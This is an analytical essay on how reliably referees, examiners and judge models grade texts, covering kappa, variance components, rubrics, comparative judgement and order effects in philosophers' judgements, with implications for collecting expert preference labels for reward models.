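The Journal of Artificial Societies and Social Simulation publishes computer models of social processes, such as the spread of opinions. Its referees come from many fields, so humanities scholars can be compared directly with other referees. In *Attitudes of Referees in a Multidisciplinary Journal*, Casnici, Grimaldo and colleagues examined the first round of reviews for 915 papers submitted between 2001 and 2011.

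Among referees from the humanities, 58% recommended acceptance or minor revisions, compared with 23% of economists, 24% of geographers, 28% of environmental scientists and 35% of all referees. Casnici and colleagues suggest that economists share an idea of what a formal model should look like and judge submissions against it, whereas humanities scholars have no such common standard.

Their explanation is plausible but hard to test with these data. The editor chose referees to suit each paper, so humanities scholars may have received different papers than economists did, and perhaps better ones. The humanities scholars were also a small group, with 152 requests to review in ten years, and those who referee papers on computer simulation may not be typical of their disciplines. Overall, the association between discipline and recommendation was weak (a Cramér's V of 0.12, on a scale from 0 to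 1).

If the difference is real, it would bias pooled labels. If humanities scholars labelled half of a collection of essays and economists labelled the other half, the first half would receive more than twice as many favourable labels, even if the essays were equally good. A judge model could then learn to treat the topics or writing styles common in the first half as signs of quality. Having both groups grade some of the same essays would reveal the problem.

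Casnici and colleagues found that recommendations were no more spread out when a paper's referees came from different disciplines than when they came from the same one. They converted the four recommendations into numbers from 1 to 4 and calculated the standard deviation for each paper. Of the 618 papers with more than one referee, 506 had referees from at least two disciplines. They take the similar spread as evidence against the usual finding that referees disagree.

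But the result only shows that mixed panels agreed about as well as single-discipline panels, and both could have agreed poorly. A small standard deviation is also likely when most referees choose the middle options, and here 66% recommended minor or major revisions. We cannot know how much of the agreement came from the papers' quality without comparing the spread within papers to the spread between them.

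### What kappa cannot show about mathematics

Referees would seem likely to agree most in mathematics, because experts can check a proof. Kappas are indeed considerably higher for conferences in mathematics and theoretical computer science than for journals in clinical neuroscience and information science. But the higher kappas don't show that mathematicians are especially good at settling whether an argument is correct, because a referee's recommendation combines a check for errors with a judgement about whether the result is interesting enough to publish.

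Suppose a journal receives 100 papers, 20 of which contain a fatal error. Two referees read all of them and never miss an error. Each also rejects half of the 80 sound papers as too dull, but their tastes are unrelated. Both referees reject the 20 flawed papers and 20 of the sound ones, and both accept another 20. They split on the remaining 40, so they agree on 60% of the papers. Since each rejects 60 papers and accepts 40, chance agreement is 0.6² + 0.4², or 52%, and

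kappa = (0.60 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.17

These referees agree perfectly about correctness, yet their kappa is the same as the average in the meta-analysis.

Less capable referees can also produce a kappa of 0.17, for example if 38 of the 100 papers are flawed and each referee independently misses one error in five. Someone who knows only the kappa cannot tell which pair is more capable, or whether a referee who missed an error was unable to find it or didn't take the time to check the proof.

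Shared taste has a much larger effect. If the two perfect error-checkers agreed on 80% of the sound papers instead of half, their kappa would rise from 0.17 to 0.67. Two referees who never noticed an error would still have a kappa of 0.6 if each accepted half of the papers and they agreed on 80% of them. The high figures in mathematics could therefore come from a close-knit community that shares a sense of which results matter.

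A philosophy journal's kappa would not show whether Pryor is right that graders have no trouble agreeing about how well somebody argues, either. He could be right even if the kappa were 0.17, because the referees might disagree only about what is worth publishing. A kappa of 0.6 would not prove him right, since a journal could have a high kappa just because it drew its referees from one school. Katzav and Vaesen (2017) argue in *Pluralism and Peer Review in Philosophy* that refereeing at leading philosophy journals has been partisan about philosophical approach.

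### Agreement about separate criteria

Some journals and funders ask referees to score each criterion separately, which avoids part of this problem. If referees agreed about the quality of an argument and differed mainly over its novelty or importance, the scores for rigour or method should be the most reliable. The single-grader reliabilities below come from Lee and from Thelwall and Hołyst.

| Where referees gave scores | Originality | Method or validity | Importance or merit |
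|---|---|---|---|
| Australian Research Council | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| Educational Psychology | not given | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| Journal of Personality and Social Psychology | not given | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| Developmental Review | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| An interdisciplinary conference | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| SciPost Physics, theoretical papers | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.39 |

Referees don't consistently agree more about method or validity than about other criteria. At the Australian Research Council, their agreement on methodology was about as poor as on originality and on scientific or theoretical merit.

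SciPost Physics, an online journal that publishes its referees' reports and scores, is the best comparison with philosophy because its theoretical papers consist mostly of argument. Thelwall and Hołyst chose theoretical physics as a nearly ideal case for agreement because the field is mature and a referee can often follow a whole paper, whereas an experimental paper may combine techniques that no single referee knows well. They compared the first two referees' scores for 505 papers, on a six-point scale from "poor" to "top".

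The intraclass correlations between the two referees' scores were only 0.40 for validity, 0.39 for significance and 0.36 for originality. The differences between the three are too small to mean anything. Adding the three scores together raised the correlation to 0.45. On each criterion, the referees gave the same score 40% to 48% of the time, and 86% of their scores were within a point of each other. But few papers received anything below a 4, and two referees who picked 4, 5 or 6 at random would be within a point of each other 78% of the time. The intraclass correlations take this into account.

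The agreement may be slightly inflated, since some referees could read the other's report before submitting their own. But the journal does not define its criteria or the points on its scale, so referees who thought alike could still have given different scores.

Alternatively, referees may have formed a general impression of each paper and given it similar scores for everything, in which case the validity scores would be a poor measure of how well they agree on validity in particular. This may have happened to some extent with significance and originality, where the correlation between the scores given by the same referee was 0.63. The correlation between validity and originality was 0.38, so referees did treat these as fairly separate questions, but they still agreed no better about validity.

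These results count against Pryor's claim, but they don't settle whether it holds for philosophy. A physicist who gives a low score for validity may be objecting to an approximation or asking for more evidence, while Pryor's graders assess how well a student supports a conclusion. But theoretical physicists share mathematical methods for checking an argument, which philosophers mostly lack, so it would be surprising if philosophers agreed easily when agreement among physicists is only 0.40.

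Referees can agree more when the questions are narrow. Thelwall and Hołyst describe a study in which nine judges assessed 36 review articles in the health sciences. Reliability was 0.87 for whether an article reported how its authors had searched for evidence, which a reader can more or less look up. It was 0.52 for whether the authors had combined the findings appropriately. It was lowest, at 0.40, for whether the conclusions followed from the data, which is the question most like the one a philosophy grader has to answer.

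## Where the differences between graders come from

A reliability of 0.5 means that half of the variation in grades reflects differences between the texts, but we can't tell from this figure what caused the other half. One grader may be harsher than another with every essay, dislike a kind of essay that the other admires, or have been tired that day. Collecting more grades would even out some of these differences but not others, and some may not be errors.

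### Four parts of a grade

Suppose many teachers mark the same pile of essays out of 100, then each marks it again later without remembering the first marks. If the variance of the marks is 72, a statistician can use the repeated marks to split it into four parts.

| Part | Meaning | Variance | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Teachers in general think some essays better than others | 36 | 6.0 |
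| Severity | Some teachers give lower marks to everything | 9 | 3.0 |
| Particular response | A teacher likes this essay more or less than colleagues do, after allowing for severity | 20 | 4.5 |
| Occasion | The same teacher would give the same essay a different mark on another day | 7 | 2.6 |

If the marks decide who passes, all four parts matter, and the reliability of one mark is 36/72, or 0.50. If one teacher marks the whole pile and only the ranking matters, severity doesn't matter, because it shifts every mark by the same amount. Reliability is then 36/63, or 0.57.

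If four teachers each mark every essay once and the organiser averages their marks, the combined variance from particular responses and occasion effects falls to a quarter, from 27 to 6.75. Reliability for ranking rises to 36/42.75, or 0.84. If one teacher marks every essay four times instead, only the occasion variance shrinks, so reliability is 36/(36 + 20 + 1.75), or 0.62. No amount of rereading could raise it above 36/56, or 0.64. Two teachers who each mark every essay once do better, with a reliability of 0.73.

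When different teachers mark different essays, their severity affects even the rankings. Differences in severity would average out over many teachers, but it takes less work to have all the teachers mark a few of the same essays. The organiser can then estimate how harsh each teacher is and adjust the other marks.

Particular responses average out only if they are unrelated to one another. Suppose that 12 of the 20 points of variance come from the school of philosophy a teacher belongs to, the other 8 are personal, and there are many schools with unrelated preferences. If all the teachers on a panel come from one school, enlarging the panel shrinks the 8 and the 7 towards zero but leaves the 12 unchanged. The average mark of a very large panel would be almost perfectly repeatable, but only 36 of its 48 points of variance, or 75%, would reflect differences that the wider profession recognises.

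Researchers can separate a teacher's stable reaction to an essay from variation between occasions only if the teacher reads the essay twice, which rarely happens. Cohen cites a review in which only seven of 75 studies reported how consistent graders were with themselves. Second readings are expensive, and a grader who remembers the first mark isn't judging independently.

Cohen's method, described in the first section, avoids this problem by inferring each grader's self-consistency from correlations with other graders. In the invented example, every pair of teachers has a correlation of 0.57, so the method would estimate each teacher's self-consistency at 0.57 too. The real figure is (36 + 20)/63, or 0.89, because a teacher's particular responses are the same at both readings. Cohen acknowledges that the method underestimates self-consistency if graders have different conceptions of a good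 essay. Two graders with a correlation of 0.57 may therefore each be very consistent but have different settled opinions.

### Severity and occasion in real grades

In *Reproducibility of peer review in clinical neuroscience*, Rothwell and Martyn analysed scores for abstracts submitted to two medical conferences. At each conference, a panel of 14 or 16 reviewers scored the abstracts from 1 to 6. Differences between the abstracts accounted for only 10% to 20% of the variance in scores, while differences in the reviewers' severity accounted for about 27% to 32%.

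Differences between abstracts account for 15% of the variance in scores and differences in reviewers' severity for 30%, so the reliability of one score is 0.15. Correcting for severity raises it only to 0.21 (0.15/0.70), because more than half of the variance comes from reviewers' responses to particular abstracts and from occasion effects. These two sources can't be separated because no reviewer scored the same abstract twice. An abstract also contains far less to judge than an essay does, so the proportions may not carry over to philosophy.

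In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, Cortes and Lawrence (2021) examine reviewers' quality scores from the 2014 meeting of NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. They attribute half of the variation in scores to the submissions and half to subjective opinion.

Philosophy referees seem to differ widely in severity. In the comments on Daily Nous' *The Questions a Referee Should Ask of the Paper They're Reviewing*, one referee reports rejecting nearly every one of the several dozen papers they have reviewed. Another says they recommended rejection in only 13 of the 67 reports they wrote in two years. These are self-reports from two people, and a third commenter suggests that editors send the more promising papers to senior philosophers, so some of the difference may come from the papers themselves.

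Graders can change many of their own verdicts on a later occasion when texts are hard to tell apart, as English examiners did with the middling history scripts. In *An experimental study of simulated grant peer review*, reviewers scored a proposal again after only two weeks and agreed moderately with their own earlier scores. They agreed more on the criteria for which the researchers had written a weakness into the proposal, possibly because they remembered weaknesses better than strengths, in which case some of their consistency came from memory.

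### How philosophers' judgements shift with order and wording

Nobody appears to have asked philosophers to grade the same essays twice, but there are good experiments on how stable their judgements about moral cases are. Most use the trolley problem. In the "switch" case, a bystander diverts a runaway boxcar from five people onto a side track, where it kills one person. In the "push" case, the bystander saves the five by pushing one person into the boxcar's path.

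Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, presented such cases in different orders to professional philosophers, academics in other fields and people outside universities, and asked them to rate how good or bad each action was. Schwitzgebel (2011) gives the percentage in each group who rated the two actions the same.

| Group | Switch case first | Push case first |
|---|---|---|
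| Non-academics | 53% | 68% |
| Academics in other fields | 55% | 71% |
| Philosophers | 54% | 73% |
| Philosophers with a PhD and a competence in ethics | 50% | 75% |

People who had just condemned the push tended to judge the switch more harshly, but those who had first accepted the switch usually still condemned the push. The order of the cases affected philosophers at least as much as other people.

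The order also seemed to affect which principles philosophers accepted. According to the doctrine of double effect, it is worse to harm someone as a means to a good end than as a foreseen side effect, which would explain why pushing is worse than switching. At the end of the questionnaire, 62% of philosophers who had seen the switch case first endorsed the doctrine, compared with 46% of those who had seen the push case first. Schwitzgebel (2012) reports a larger gap when the researchers also varied the order of a second pair of cases, about moral luck. Endorsement was 70% when both orders favoured treating the cases in each pair differently and 28% when both favoured treating them alike. Among ethics specialists, the figures were 62% and 29%.

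This effect on principles did not reappear in a larger experiment. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Among the philosophers, 59% endorsed the doctrine when they saw the switch case first and 62% when they saw it second. The researchers note that too few philosophers took a version close enough to the original for a proper comparison.

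The effect of order on ratings of the cases themselves did hold up. Participants saw the switch case and either the push case or one in which a lever drops the victim in front of the boxcar. On a scale from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad), they rated the switch 3.2 on average when it came first and 4.2 when it came second. The regression results imply that order accounted for about 8% of the variation in ratings for the switch, 2% for the drop and less than 1% for the push. In the invented example, the occasion part is 7/72 of the variance, or about 10%, but order is only one of the things that can change between readings.

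Wording had a much larger effect. Participants read about a disaster, such as a disease expected to kill 800 people, and chose between two programmes. One would certainly save 200 people, while the other had a one in four chance of saving everyone and a three in four chance of saving nobody. Among philosophers, 32% chose the gamble when the options were described by how many people would be saved, and 79% chose it when the same options were described by how many would die. The figures for non-philosophers were 43% and 83%.

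The researchers told half of the participants to consider arguments for and against each action and other ways of describing the case, and made them wait at least 15 seconds before answering. These participants took about twice as long, but order and wording affected their answers just as much. Philosophers who claimed expertise on these very problems, or said they already had stable opinions, were no less affected than the others.

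One objection is that the wording gave philosophers a good reason to answer differently. "200 people will be saved" might mean that at least 200 will be saved, and "600 people will die" that at least 600 will die. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that such readings should have the same effect whether the scenario comes first or second. But participants' second answers moved towards what people chose under the opposite wording, as if the first scenario had anchored them. Schwitzgebel and Cushman accept that some other rational explanation remains possible. *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (2021), a guest post on the news site Daily Nous, says that other researchers have since confirmed the order effects.

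Schwitzgebel (2015) concludes that philosophers' judgements about cases may be too unstable to support philosophical theories. Any such instability would affect grading less directly, because a grader considers a whole essay and can recognise a good argument even when a premise seems false. But an essay on the ethics of killing may rest on the claim that it is permissible to flip the switch that diverts the trolley, and a grader who has just read an essay about pushing someone in front of the trolley may find that claim less plausible.

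Averaging removes an order effect only if the graders read in different orders. If they all read the essays in the same order, the effect shifts all their marks for a given essay in the same direction, so it looks like a difference between essays and raises measured reliability. Similarly, giving another thousand philosophers the disease problem worded in terms of deaths would only give a more precise estimate of how philosophers answer that version.

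Stable traits can influence philosophers too. Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite a study in which experts' judgements about free will varied with their personality. This influence would be part of a grader's particular response, because personality changes little between the first reading and the second.

### Disagreement that may be reasonable

So far, everything except the text part has counted as error. Lee objects that this assumes each submission has one overall quality, which every competent referee is trying to measure. If that assumption is wrong, low reliability results partly from asking several questions and recording the answers on one scale.

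Editors often deliberately ask referees different questions. They may choose one referee for theoretical knowledge and another for statistics, and the two may rightly give different verdicts on a paper with a strong theory and weak statistics. Lee doesn't count such verdicts as a disagreement about the same thing.

Graders who assess the same qualities can also weight them differently. Suppose two graders agree that one essay deserves 8 for rigour and 4 for originality, and that another deserves 5 and 8. If the first grader gives rigour 70% of the weight and originality 30%, she prefers the first essay by 6.8 to 5.9, while a second grader who reverses those weights prefers the other essay by 7.1 to 5.2.

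Lee argues that referees differ in more than the weight they give each criterion. Surveys have found that journal editors within a discipline largely agree about those weights. But as the philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn observed, two scientists can both value accuracy and still disagree about which theory is more accurate, because they differ about which phenomena are most important to get right. Two referees can likewise both value novelty and disagree about whether a paper is novel. If Lee is right, agreement should be low even on separate criteria, as it was at the Australian Research Council, and referees should comment on different things. Lee cites an analysis of more than 400 reviews of 153 psychology manuscripts, in which pairs of referees rarely made the same critical points but also rarely contradicted each other.

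Lee's argument could justify much of the particular response, which is 20 of the 36 points of non-text variance in the invented example. It doesn't justify the 7 points of occasion variance, since a considered view about novelty shouldn't change from one week to the next. Nor does it explain most of the 9 points for severity. Two graders may have reasons for setting different standards, but often they just use the scale differently.

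Even for the particular response, the evidence is weaker than it looks, because careless referees would also disagree about separate criteria and notice different faults. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would have to check whether referees reach the same verdict on a second reading and judge other papers consistently. For example, a grader who marks an essay down for unoriginality should also mark down other unoriginal essays. Lee admits that nobody knows how much of the variance is reasonable, and thinks the case for reasonable disagreement is clearest when a field is divided between rival theories and there isn't yet enough evidence to settle which is right.

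Differences in expertise probably explain little of the disagreement about grant proposals. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding Applications*, accounting for reviewers' level of expertise reduced the unexplained variance by only 2.4%. More expert reviewers gave slightly worse scores. These results only partly test Lee's point, because two referees can be equally expert in different things.

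Reasonable disagreement can still produce arbitrary results. Lee cites a study in which a new panel of referees would have reversed about a quarter of the US National Science Foundation's funding decisions, which the study attributed to the "luck of the reviewer draw". Lee suggests that fields such as philosophy reduce this problem by having many prestigious journals, so an unlucky author can try again. When one expert labels an essay for a judge model, usually no other expert grades it, so the label depends on which expert happened to read it.

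### Journals that favour one approach

Trying another journal helps only if its referees have different preferences. Katzav and Vaesen present evidence that leading philosophy journals have favoured the same approaches, starting with the British journal Mind.

G. E. Moore, a founder of analytic philosophy, became editor of the journal Mind in 1921. At first it published work from many schools, including British idealism, which holds that reality is ultimately mind-like. From 1926 until at least 1940, it printed only three full-length papers in favour of absolute idealism and none in favour of the rival pluralistic form. It published at least 12 papers in philosophical psychology from 1920 to 1923, but only eight from 1926 to 1939. Gilbert Ryle, who succeeded Moore in 1948, kept the journal largely to analytic approaches and published less history of philosophy.

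These counts cover only published papers, so idealists might have stopped submitting or lost the argument. Katzav and Vaesen reply that the change was sudden, that Moore decided on submissions essentially alone, and that other British journals went on publishing idealists. They also reject the account that a new orthodoxy won a debate in Mind in the 1930s, because they find no such debate there. The case against Moore is fairly strong, but it remains indirect without records of rejected papers.

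They make the same charge, more tentatively, against recent journals. In their view, "rigour" in mainstream philosophy partly means arguing against opponents from starting points that currently cited authors accept, and "clarity" partly means being easy for other mainstream philosophers to follow. An editor who picks referees with similar commitments can expect them to agree with each other.

This kind of partisanship can therefore make grades look more reliable. In the invented example with 12 points of variance for schools, the correlation between two graders, after correcting for severity, is 36/63, or 0.57, if they come from different schools and 48/63, or 0.76, if they come from the same one. A journal that recruited from one school would look better run than a pluralistic one, although its verdicts would be a worse guide to what the whole profession thinks.

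Lee's argument may excuse an idealist and an analytic philosopher who each prefer work from their own school, but not an editor who consults only one of them. Katzav and Vaesen think such selection is especially hard to defend in philosophy, which has no established reliable way to answer its main questions. They want more varied editorial boards and much less selective journals. Collecting labels from varied graders would lower measured agreement but bring the average closer to the true score, as long as no school is heavily over-represented.

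### Mistakes and objections

Low agreement among referees may also matter less if their main job is to catch errors. Wray (2025) argues in *Is the Lack of Inter-referee Reliability a Threat?* that critics overemphasize agreement and that peer review is effective at finding mistakes.

The two claims are compatible. If a paper contains a fatal error and each of two referees independently has a 60% chance of noticing it, they will disagree about the paper 48% of the time. But at least one will notice the error 84% of the time, and the editor can then check it. The disagreement is still due to one referee's mistake, but it does little harm as long as somebody reads the reports. If a developer keeps only the scores and averages a 2 from the referee who found the error with an 8 from the one who missed it, the paper gets a 5, which doesn't show that anyone found a fatal error.

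But Lee cites studies in which referees missed basic statistical mistakes. Wray's defence also does not cover disagreement about sound papers. Cortes and Lawrence followed the papers submitted to NeurIPS in 2014 and found that reviewers' quality scores did not correlate with later citations among accepted papers, but did among rejected papers that were published elsewhere. Citations are a rough measure of quality, but the pattern fits Boudreau's conclusion about filtering and ranking.

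Philosophers also dispute what counts as a mistake. Richard Yetter Chappell, a philosopher at the University of Miami, claims nearly the opposite of what Pryor does. He complains that referees too often recommend rejection merely because they can think of objections, and Daily Nous quotes him as saying that they "systematically overweight (often idiosyncratic) judgments about whether the argument is successful".

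One referee who replied to Chappell explains how the habit can arise without hostility. A referee can often spot an objection using little beyond the paper itself, and so can be confident about it. Judging originality requires knowing the literature, and this referee has more than once admired a paper only to find that others had already made the same points. A cautious referee therefore gives objections more weight. Similarly, when researchers in the grant experiment made the proposed approach or the investigator weaker, reviewers also gave lower ratings for significance, innovation and environment, although the descriptions of these hadn't changed.

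If Chappell is right, part of the particular response comes from referees treating their own rejection of a premise as a fault in the paper, which is neither a reasonable difference in values nor a random slip. Averaging would help where referees reject different premises, but not where graduate schools have taught a whole generation to hunt for objections. Chappell admits it is very hard to know how much influence this habit has, and some referees in the discussion say they recommend rejection mainly because papers ignore the literature or overlook obvious problems.

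Chappell's remedy is for referees to ask what is interesting and original about the paper, whether it contains egregious errors, and how cogent its central arguments are. They should also ask whether most other experts would share their verdict on those arguments, and whether a well-informed reader with no settled view might reasonably be moved. They should then compare the paper with others in the journal and estimate how likely it is to be cited, taught or remembered.

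Referees who answer the question about other experts estimate the true score as well as giving their own opinion. A referee who writes "I think the argument fails, but most specialists would disagree" separates their own view from the shared judgement, which they couldn't do with a single grade. The prediction could still be wrong, since referees may misjudge their colleagues as easily as papers. But an editor with a second report can compare the prediction with what another specialist thought, and over many papers could learn which referees know when their own views are unusual.

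## What raises agreement, and when agreement misleads

Schools and exam boards have long tried to make graders agree more. They can average several grades, let graders discuss an essay, supply a rubric, train the graders together, or ask which of two essays is better rather than for a mark. Developers who collect expert labels can use the same methods. All of them can raise measured agreement, but some of the gain may come from graders relying more on the features of an essay that are easiest to see.

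### Rubrics

A holistic rubric describes the overall quality expected at each grade, while an analytic rubric has a separate scale for each criterion. Research on rubrics is mostly favourable. *A review of rubric use in higher education* concludes that they can lead graders to "a relatively common interpretation of student performance", though it calls for more rigorous studies. In *Reliability and validity of rubrics for assessment through writing*, Rezaei and Lovorn (2010) cite Jonsson and Svingby's 2007 review of 75 studies, among other works, as evidence that teachers grade more reliably with a rubric. But much of this research counts how often two graders' scores are within one point of each other. This is a lenient test, because two people choosing at random on a five-point scale will be that close 52% of the time.

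Rezaei and Lovorn tested whether a rubric makes graders concentrate on content. They wrote two answers to a question about economic globalisation. One was polished but didn't properly answer the question and cited no sources. The other answered every part and used suitable sources, but contained 20 deliberate mistakes in spelling, grammar and structure. More than 300 students, some of them working teachers, each graded one of the two answers on a 100-point scale, first without a rubric and then with one. The rubric reserved only 10 points for writing mechanics.

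| Graders | Essay | Mean without rubric | Mean with rubric | Standard deviation without | Standard deviation with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education students | Polished non-answer | 79.6 | 68.0 | 10.5 | 15.1 |
| Education students | Full answer with mistakes | 72.8 | 58.5 | 10.0 | 15.0 |
| Business students | Polished non-answer | 67.8 | 58.4 | 10.2 | 14.3 |
| Business students | Full answer with mistakes | 73.1 | 59.2 | 12.6 | 14.9 |

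In all four groups, the marks for the same essay were more spread out with the rubric. The rubric also didn't strengthen the preference for the better answer. Education students preferred the polished non-answer by about 7 points without the rubric and by 9.5 with it. Business students preferred the full answer by about 5 points without the rubric, but had almost no preference with it.

The scores for each criterion suggest that a good first impression raised graders' marks on everything else. Graders gave the polished essay an average of 18 out of 25 for addressing the question, compared with 16 for the essay that did address it. They also gave it 8.7 out of 15 for citations, although it had none. The essay with real sources got 9.3.

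The wider spread doesn't prove that the rubric lowered reliability. Each person graded only one essay, so graders may have used more of the scale, which could also have widened the gaps between essays of different quality. The graders also had no training with this rubric. Rezaei and Lovorn point out that students who know their subject usually write well too, but a language model can write fluently even when its argument is bad, so a grader of AI-written philosophy will see polished non-answers more often than a teacher does.

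### Training

In 1912, Daniel Starch and Edward Elliott sent copies of two English papers to 200 American schools and found that teachers' marks differed by as much as 37 points on one paper and 44 on the other. Brimi (2011), in *Reliability of Grading High School Work in English*, repeated the experiment with teachers in a single school district who had all learned the same grading scheme, which divides writing into seven traits, such as ideas, organisation and word choice. The teachers trained for 16 hours over two summer days and for another two or three hours in follow-up sessions.

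They then graded the same student essay. The 73 who marked it out of 100 gave it between 50 and 96, a slightly wider range than in 1912. Ten marks amounted to an A, 18 to a B, 30 to a C, nine to a D and six to a fail.

This is discouraging, but it doesn't show that training is useless, because no untrained group graded the essay for comparison and the teachers decided for themselves how many points each trait was worth. The essay was called "Why Abortion Should Be Illegal", and Brimi concedes that the teachers' own views may have affected their marks. Brimi didn't record those views, so we can't tell how much of the spread came from them. Some teachers also penalised the student for not stating the thesis at the start. Brimi considers a delayed thesis sensible on a controversial topic, but the state's writing test discouraged it.

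In *Multiple marking methods as alternatives to single marker analytical essay marking*, Walland and Benton (2026) write that the training, marking schemes and monitoring used by English exam boards have been less successful than the boards hoped. However, in *Investigating a new method for standardising essay marking using levels-based mark schemes*, Greatorex, Sutch and colleagues (2019) found that examiners marked history essays more reliably after the boards' traditional training than after practising by ranking essays.

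### Comparing essays instead of marking them

In comparative judgement, a grader reads two essays and says which is better. The psychologist L. L. Thurstone laid the basis for the method in 1927, suggesting that people compare two things more consistently than they rate one by itself. Comparison also removes the effect of differences in severity, since a harsh grader and a lenient one can still choose the same essay.

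The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952, turns these choices into a scale. It assumes that every essay has a single quality score and that the difference between two scores determines how often graders prefer one essay to the other. Whitehouse and Pollitt (2012), in *Using Adaptive Comparative Judgement to Obtain a Highly Reliable Rank Order*, use an equivalent formula:

log(chance that A wins / chance that B wins) = score of A − score of B

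If A's score is 1 higher than B's, A should win about 2.7 times for every loss, or 73% of the time. If B's score is also 1 higher than C's, A should beat C 88% of the time, even if nobody has compared them. To find the scores, a computer starts with rough guesses, calculates how many comparisons each essay should have won, and adjusts the scores until the predictions match the actual wins. Whitehouse and Pollitt ranked 564 geography essays this way with about 3,450 comparisons, out of nearly 159,000 possible pairs.

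They reported a reliability of 0.97, far higher than any figure for essay marking in the earlier sections. However, after a few rounds their adaptive software mostly paired essays with similar scores, to avoid wasting time on obvious choices. Bramley and Wheadon (2015), in *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment*, showed by simulation that adaptive pairing can greatly inflate reliability and can produce figures above 0.8 even from random data.

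Suppose, for example, that graders decide every comparison by tossing a coin. An essay that wins its first few tosses is then paired with other early winners. It wins about half of these comparisons, but its score stays high because its opponents also have high scores. With random pairing, it would mostly face average opponents, and its score would fall back towards the average.

Adaptive pairing also inflates reliability with real essays. On a set of English essays by 16-year-olds, it gave a reported reliability of 0.97, which fell to 0.84 after researchers corrected for the inflation. Random pairing gave 0.72, but its scores correlated slightly better with outside measures. *Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement (ACJ) as an assessment tool*, an article sympathetic to the method, accepts that the adaptive part had a problem. Split-halves reliability is a more direct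 check, and *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, by Kinnear, Jones and Davies, describes it as widely used. Researchers divide the judges into two groups, build a scale from each group's choices and see how well the two scales agree.

Even with random pairing, comparative judgement looks more reliable than marking partly because it combines so many verdicts. *Rank ordering versus marking* (Holmes, Black and Morin, 2017) tested three methods on 60 answers to each of three history exam questions. When examiners marked the answers, the average correlation between two examiners was 0.52 to 0.54. When each examiner ranked all the answers from best to worst, it was 0.50 to 0.57. Comparative judgement had a reliability of 0.87 or 0.88, but this was for a scale built from the choices of 12 to 15 examiners, with 23 to 27 comparisons for each answer. If one examiner's marks have a reliability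 of 0.53, the average of six or seven examiners' marks would be about as reliable as that scale.

The results for ranking suggest that comparing essays doesn't in itself make a grader more reliable, although the examiners who ranked the answers had less experience than those who marked them. Benton and Gallacher reached a similar conclusion in *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking?* They used English essays that 17 markers had marked and judges had compared in pairs. The comparisons predicted students' results on related tests better than a single mark did, and about as well as the average of two marks. Benton and Gallacher then replaced each judge with one of the markers and chose the essay with the higher mark as the winner. These artificial comparisons predicted the test results at least as well as the real ones.

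The advantage therefore seems to come from using many graders. A comparison took about half as long as marking an essay once, but the judges needed so many comparisons that they spent 23.5 minutes per essay, compared with 14 minutes for marking it twice.

Developers often collect preference labels in the same form. They use the labels to train judge models, known as reward models, typically with the Bradley–Terry formula. But an answer may appear in only one comparison, rather than 25. Under this formula, if one answer's score is 1 higher than the other's, an annotator will pick the worse answer 27% of the time, and two annotators will agree on only 61% of such pairs. A reliability of 0.88 for a scale of history essays is therefore weak evidence about the reliability of one preference label.

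### How agreement can rise while validity falls

Suppose a grade depends on the strength of an essay's argument and on its presentation, which vary equally and independently across a pile of essays. A single grader can judge presentation with a reliability of 0.9 but argument with only 0.4. The table shows the effect of shifting weight from argument to presentation.

| Weight on argument | Weight on presentation | Reliability of one grade | Correlation of one grade with true strength of argument | Same correlation for the average of 20 graders |
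|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 0.41 | 0.62 | 0.94 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.69 |
| 20% | 80% | 0.84 | 0.22 | 0.24 |

Putting most of the weight on presentation doubles the grade's reliability but makes it nearly useless as a measure of argument. Averaging can correct the unreliable grades in the first row, but it can't correct those in the last row, because they consistently measure presentation instead of argument. This problem would be smaller in a normal class, where students who argue well tend to write well.

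Rubric designers may shift the weight unintentionally because they prefer criteria that graders can apply consistently. Rezaei and Lovorn cite the education writer Alfie Kohn's point that graders agree more easily about things like spelling and organisation. The senior examiners in the history study recognised that the need for reliable marking sometimes made it harder to capture certain qualities. Brimi describes 15 teachers who regularly swapped papers to keep their grading unbiased. According to the researcher who studied them, their rubric had more to do with whether students could follow a rigid five-paragraph form than with how persuasive they were.

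Pollitt argues that adding up many small judgements favours reliability over validity, and that in some cases an expert should judge the performance as a whole. But comparative judgement can be superficial too. Walland and Benton told judges that "gut reaction/instinct is fine", and Benton and Gallacher estimated 3.5 minutes per comparison, which is less than two minutes per essay. A judge may be able to recognise good English in that time, but finding the step where a philosophical argument fails can take much longer.

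Removing unusual graders also raises agreement. Holmes and colleagues dropped one judge whose choices fitted the overall scale badly, which raised the reliability for that question from 0.87 to 0.88. Walland and Benton removed one too. This improves the scale if the judge was careless. But a judge who noticed a flaw everyone else missed, or who had a different but defensible idea of a good essay, would also fit badly. Developers who keep only the philosophers who agree with the majority would get more consistent labels, but they could lose the graders who notice weak reasoning in a polished essay.

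### When judge models agree

*Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (Song, Zheng and Xu, 2026) argues that judge models often agree because they respond to the same surface features. In the study, three leading models from 2025 (Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) scored 32 other language models' responses to 100 writing tasks. The judges all used the same checklist for each task.

When the researchers averaged each model's scores over all the tasks, the judges ranked the 32 models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.99. For individual answers, the correlation was only 0.72, and the intraclass correlation for absolute agreement was 0.67. Agreement on individual answers matters more for training, because each reward depends on the score of one answer.

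The judges also agreed less about answers from better models. The average correlation was 0.81 for models without instruction training, 0.76 for reasoning models, and 0.62 for the highest-scoring model. Song and colleagues think surface features are enough to identify bad writing but not to tell good answers apart. But a strong model's answers may vary less in quality, which would also lower the correlation.

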